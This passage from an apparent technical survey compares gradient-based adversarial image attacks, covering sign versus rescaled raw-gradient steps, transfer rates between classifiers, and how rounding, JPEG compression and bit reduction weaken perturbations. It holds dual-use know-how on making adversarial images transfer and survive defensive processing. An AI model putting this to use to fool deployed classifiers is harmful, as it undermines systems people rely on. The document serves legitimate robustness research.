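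| Step | Changes to the four pixels | Average change | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Raw, same L2 length | 1.85, 0.62, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Raw, same average change | 2.40, 0.80, 0.40, 0.40 | 1 | 2.59 |

If the gradient never changed, ten steps of the sign attack with a limit of 10 would move all four pixels by 10. Ten steps of the attack with the same L2 length would move them by 10, 6.2, 3.1 and 3.1, because clipping stops the first pixel at 10. This attack would still raise the linearised loss 21% less than the sign attack.

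In a real network the gradient does change, and its small entries easily change sign. Sign steps give these unreliable entries the same weight as the large ones. Zhang and colleagues think this is why repeated FGSM transfers poorly, and that momentum helps because it adds up the gradients from earlier steps.

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* tests the rescaled step on 1,000 images with ten steps and a limit of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. For images made on Inception v3, matching the L2 length raised the success rate from 29.4% to 41.9% on Inception v4 and from 21.2% to 28.1% on DenseNet-161. Success on Inception v3 itself stayed at 100%.

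A second version ranks the gradient entries by magnitude and scales the step so that the K-th smallest entry produces a change of α. This raised the two transfer rates further, to 48.7% and 36.5%. Across all its untargeted tests on other networks, the paper reports an average gain of 9.5 percentage points and a maximum of 27.5.

Some of the second version's gain may come from longer steps. For ordinary networks, the researchers set K to 120,000 out of 268,203 values. If the gradient is Gaussian, the resulting step is about 1.7 times as long as the sign step in L2 norm. They also chose K by measuring transfer from Inception v3 to networks that appear in the final results, which favours their method. The comparison fixes only the largest change to any one value, so we can't tell from the success rates whether the images that transfer better are also more visibly distorted.

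### Transfer with a smaller average change

Zhang and colleagues do report the average change, and they test the harder problem of making another network give a chosen wrong label. They make each image using three networks together and test it on a fourth, again with ten steps and a limit of 16. The last two columns show results with three common aids to transfer added: randomly resizing the image, smoothing the gradient and using a different loss.

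| Attack | Success | Average change | Success with aids | Average change with aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 0.8% | 3.2 | 15.2% | 3.3 |
| Repeated FGSM with momentum | 3.5% | 9.8 | 29.2% | 10.1 |
| Rescaled raw gradient | 5.0% | 3.8 | 35.2% | 3.9 |

Repeated FGSM's average change is far below the limit because a value reaches 16 only if all ten steps move it the same way. Momentum makes the signs steadier, so more values end up near the limit. The rescaled gradient transferred better than momentum with less than half the average change. It also transferred far more often than repeated FGSM with only a slightly larger change, which is good evidence that the direction matters. However, when ResNet-152 was the fourth network, momentum transferred better than the rescaled gradient in the test with all three aids, at 17.6% compared with 15.4%.

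Zhang and colleagues treat the average change as a measure of visibility, but the average doesn't measure how concentrated the change is, and the raw gradient puts more of its change into a few pixels. They also follow the convention that a limit of 16 keeps a perturbation invisible, but Redgrave and Czajka's participants recognised perturbations over 80% of the time at a limit of 8.

### Adaptive step sizes

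*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the gradient by a factor γ. The simple version uses the same γ for every image, chosen on separate validation images.

In the adaptive version, a small neural network receives the current image and its gradient and outputs a value of γ for that step. Training uses two classifiers, one to supply the gradient for the attack and another to measure how much the resulting image raises the loss. When the researchers used a single classifier, the small network learned to make γ as large as possible, which raised success on that classifier but greatly reduced transfer.

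The simple version improved several existing attacks on ImageNet. One of these attacks smooths the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on exact positions. The simple version raised its transfer from Inception-ResNet v2 to eight other ordinary networks by 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points, while reducing the average change from 10.3 to 8.9 brightness steps and the root-mean-square change from 11.1 to 9.7.

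The perturbations therefore became smaller in both L1 and L2 size while transferring more often. They were still large, since their average of 8.9 is about three times the smallest noticeable change over mid-grey under the *GreedyFool* formula.

Yuan and colleagues also derive weaker interactions between the changes to different pixels for their method, a property that earlier research linked to better transfer. But the derivation ignores clipping and treats the sign function as if it multiplied the gradient by a large number, so it supports taking shorter steps rather than following the raw gradient's direction.

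### Sampling and unscaled gradients

Han, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, combine gradient rescaling with sampling. Most gradient entries are extremely small, so the attack uses a logarithm to compress the range of magnitudes before mapping them to a scale that suits the pixel values. Small entries also fluctuate from point to point, so the attack averages the gradient at the current image with gradients at 12 nearby points, each a random step from the previous one.

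Sampling and rescaling together raised the transfer success rate from 44.3% to 83.5% for images made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4. Sampling accounts for most of the gain. In a separate test that also transformed the images, the success rate for the same pair was 84.0% with neither change, 91.4% with sampling only, and 92.6% with both. Han and colleagues estimate that rescaling adds about 2 percentage points on top of sampling. Sampling requires 13 gradients per step instead of one.

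Using the raw gradient instead of its sign, without rescaling it, can make adversarial images transfer much less well to other models. *Rethinking PGD Attack* compares PGD, the clipped raw attack and RGD on adversarial ImageNet images made against a ResNet-50, with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Tested on | PGD (sign) | Raw gradient, clipped every step | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 54.5% | 24.3% | 59.4% |
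| VGG-19 | 51.1% | 26.5% | 59.4% |
| Inception v3 | 29.0% | 22.4% | 34.8% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 | 12.1% | 12.6% | 12.8% |

The clipped raw attack probably did poorly partly because it multiplies every gradient by the same α. When the network classifies an image confidently, the gradient is tiny, so the attack barely changes the image. Rescaling the gradient at each step avoids this, and RGD reduces the problem by letting small gradients add up without losing the large ones to clipping.

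The ordinary target networks in these transfer tests are all convolutional and date from 2020 or earlier. The gains may not carry over to newer transformer networks or to models that combine images with text.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, so weakening the perturbation slightly is enough to restore the correct label. Saving the image as an 8-bit file can do this, because it rounds every pixel value to a whole number.

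Suppose the logit gap is 3 and the gradient difference is (6, 2, 1, 1) per brightness step. DeepFool's formula gives a smallest L2 perturbation of 3/42 times the gradient difference, or about (0.43, 0.14, 0.07, 0.07). All four changes are below half a step, so rounding removes them and the saved file is identical to the original. The smallest whole-number perturbation that changes the classification raises the first pixel by 1. Its L2 size is 1, more than twice the 0.46 of the unrounded perturbation.

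The strongest minimum-norm attacks work at this scale. If SuperDeepFool's median perturbation on an ordinary ResNet-50 were spread evenly over the image, rounding would erase every change, because each would be far smaller than half a step. Real perturbations are more concentrated, so some changes may survive.

*What If Adversarial Samples Were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) shows that ordinary rounding can destroy a perturbation's effect, and proposes a way of rounding that preserves the wrong label. In the four-pixel example, rounding the first change up to 1 instead of down to 0 would preserve it.

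Attacks that round pixel values during the search avoid the problem. FGV's line search, as Rozsa and colleagues run it, tests only images with whole-number values, so the image it finds stays adversarial when saved without compression. The same is true of Boundary Projection when it rounds after every step.

### Compression and photography

JPEG compression splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table, rounds the result, and later multiplies it by the same number.

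Suppose a perturbation raises a pattern's strength from 4 to 16. If the table entry is 40, both strengths round to 0 and the change disappears. If the entry is 10, the original strength rounds to 0 and the altered one to 20, so the change grows from 12 to 20.

JPEG tables generally have larger entries for finer patterns, because people notice errors there less. Larger entries discard more detail, so, all else being equal, compression is more likely to remove an attack's changes if they are hidden in fine patterns, as SSAH's are.

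Some defences reduce the number of bits per pixel before classification. With 4 bits, there are only 16 levels, spaced 17 brightness steps apart. Values of 120 and 123 both round to 119, so a change from one to the other disappears, but a change from 126 to 129 becomes a change from 119 to 136. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 3 disappears in 14 of 17 cases and becomes a change of 17 in the other three. The average change stays the same, but the perturbation becomes much noisier.

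Tests against these defences show no sign that large raw-gradient steps are more fragile than large sign steps. Yuan and colleagues used images made on Inception-ResNet v2 to attack networks protected by JPEG compression and by bit reduction. TIM is the gradient-smoothing attack described above. VT adjusts the gradient using its variation at the previous step, and EMI averages gradients at several points along the previous direction.

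| Attack | Average change, sign → raw | Success against JPEG, sign → raw | Success against bit reduction, sign → raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIM | 10.3 → 8.9 | 75.3% → 76.6% | 42.4% → 43.9% |
| VT | 10.0 → 9.5 | 80.2% → 83.6% | 50.6% → 52.5% |
| EMI | 10.5 → 9.4 | 87.8% → 90.3% | 58.9% → 60.9% |

The raw versions succeeded slightly more often with smaller perturbations. The success rates also depend on how well each attack transfers, so they don't directly measure how many perturbations the compression destroyed. Still, they suggest that minimum-norm images are fragile because their perturbations are small and leave them near the decision boundary, not because the attack follows the raw gradient.

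Printing and photographing an image adds blur, noise and uneven lighting. For *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. Many still fooled the classifier, but those made with one-step FGSM survived more often than those made with iterative attacks. They suggested that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which the camera destroys more easily. In separate digital tests, changing the brightness and contrast did little harm to the perturbations, while blur, noise and JPEG compression did more.

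### The price of a margin

An attacker can prepare for such losses by pushing the image further past the boundary, for example with Carlini and Wagner's confidence margin κ. For a linear classifier with logit gap G and gradient difference w, this raises the L2 norm of the smallest perturbation from G/‖w‖₂ to (G + κ)/‖w‖₂.

If processing removes a share r of the perturbation's effect on the logits, the image keeps its wrong label only when (1 − r)(G + κ) > G, which means κ > rG/(1 − r). The perturbation must then be at least 1/(1 − r) times the minimum length. The table gives the thresholds for G = 4.

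| Share of the effect removed | Margin needed | Size relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 36 | 10 |

Processing can also shift the logits in ways unrelated to the perturbation. If these shifts are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an image exactly on the boundary keeps its wrong label half the time. A margin of 1 raises this to 84%, and a margin of 2 to 98%. With a gap of 4, these margins make the perturbation 25% and 50% longer.

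The margin needed can be smaller than the formula gives, because processing often removes a smaller share of a larger perturbation. In the four-pixel rounding example, rounding removes the entire effect of the smallest perturbation, so the formula gives an infinite margin. But lengthening the perturbation by 20% raises the first change from 0.43 to 0.51, which rounds to 1 and is enough to produce the wrong label.

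None of the rescaling studies varies the margin while measuring both survival and visible distortion, so they don't show how much one changes with the other in photographs. Their limit of 16 also allows far larger changes than a minimum-norm attack makes.

An attacker who knows how the image will be processed doesn't need to choose a margin in advance. The line search can round and compress each trial image before checking its label, then keep the shortest step that still fools the classifier. This adds only the distortion needed for that processing, but the image may not survive a different compression setting or being photographed.
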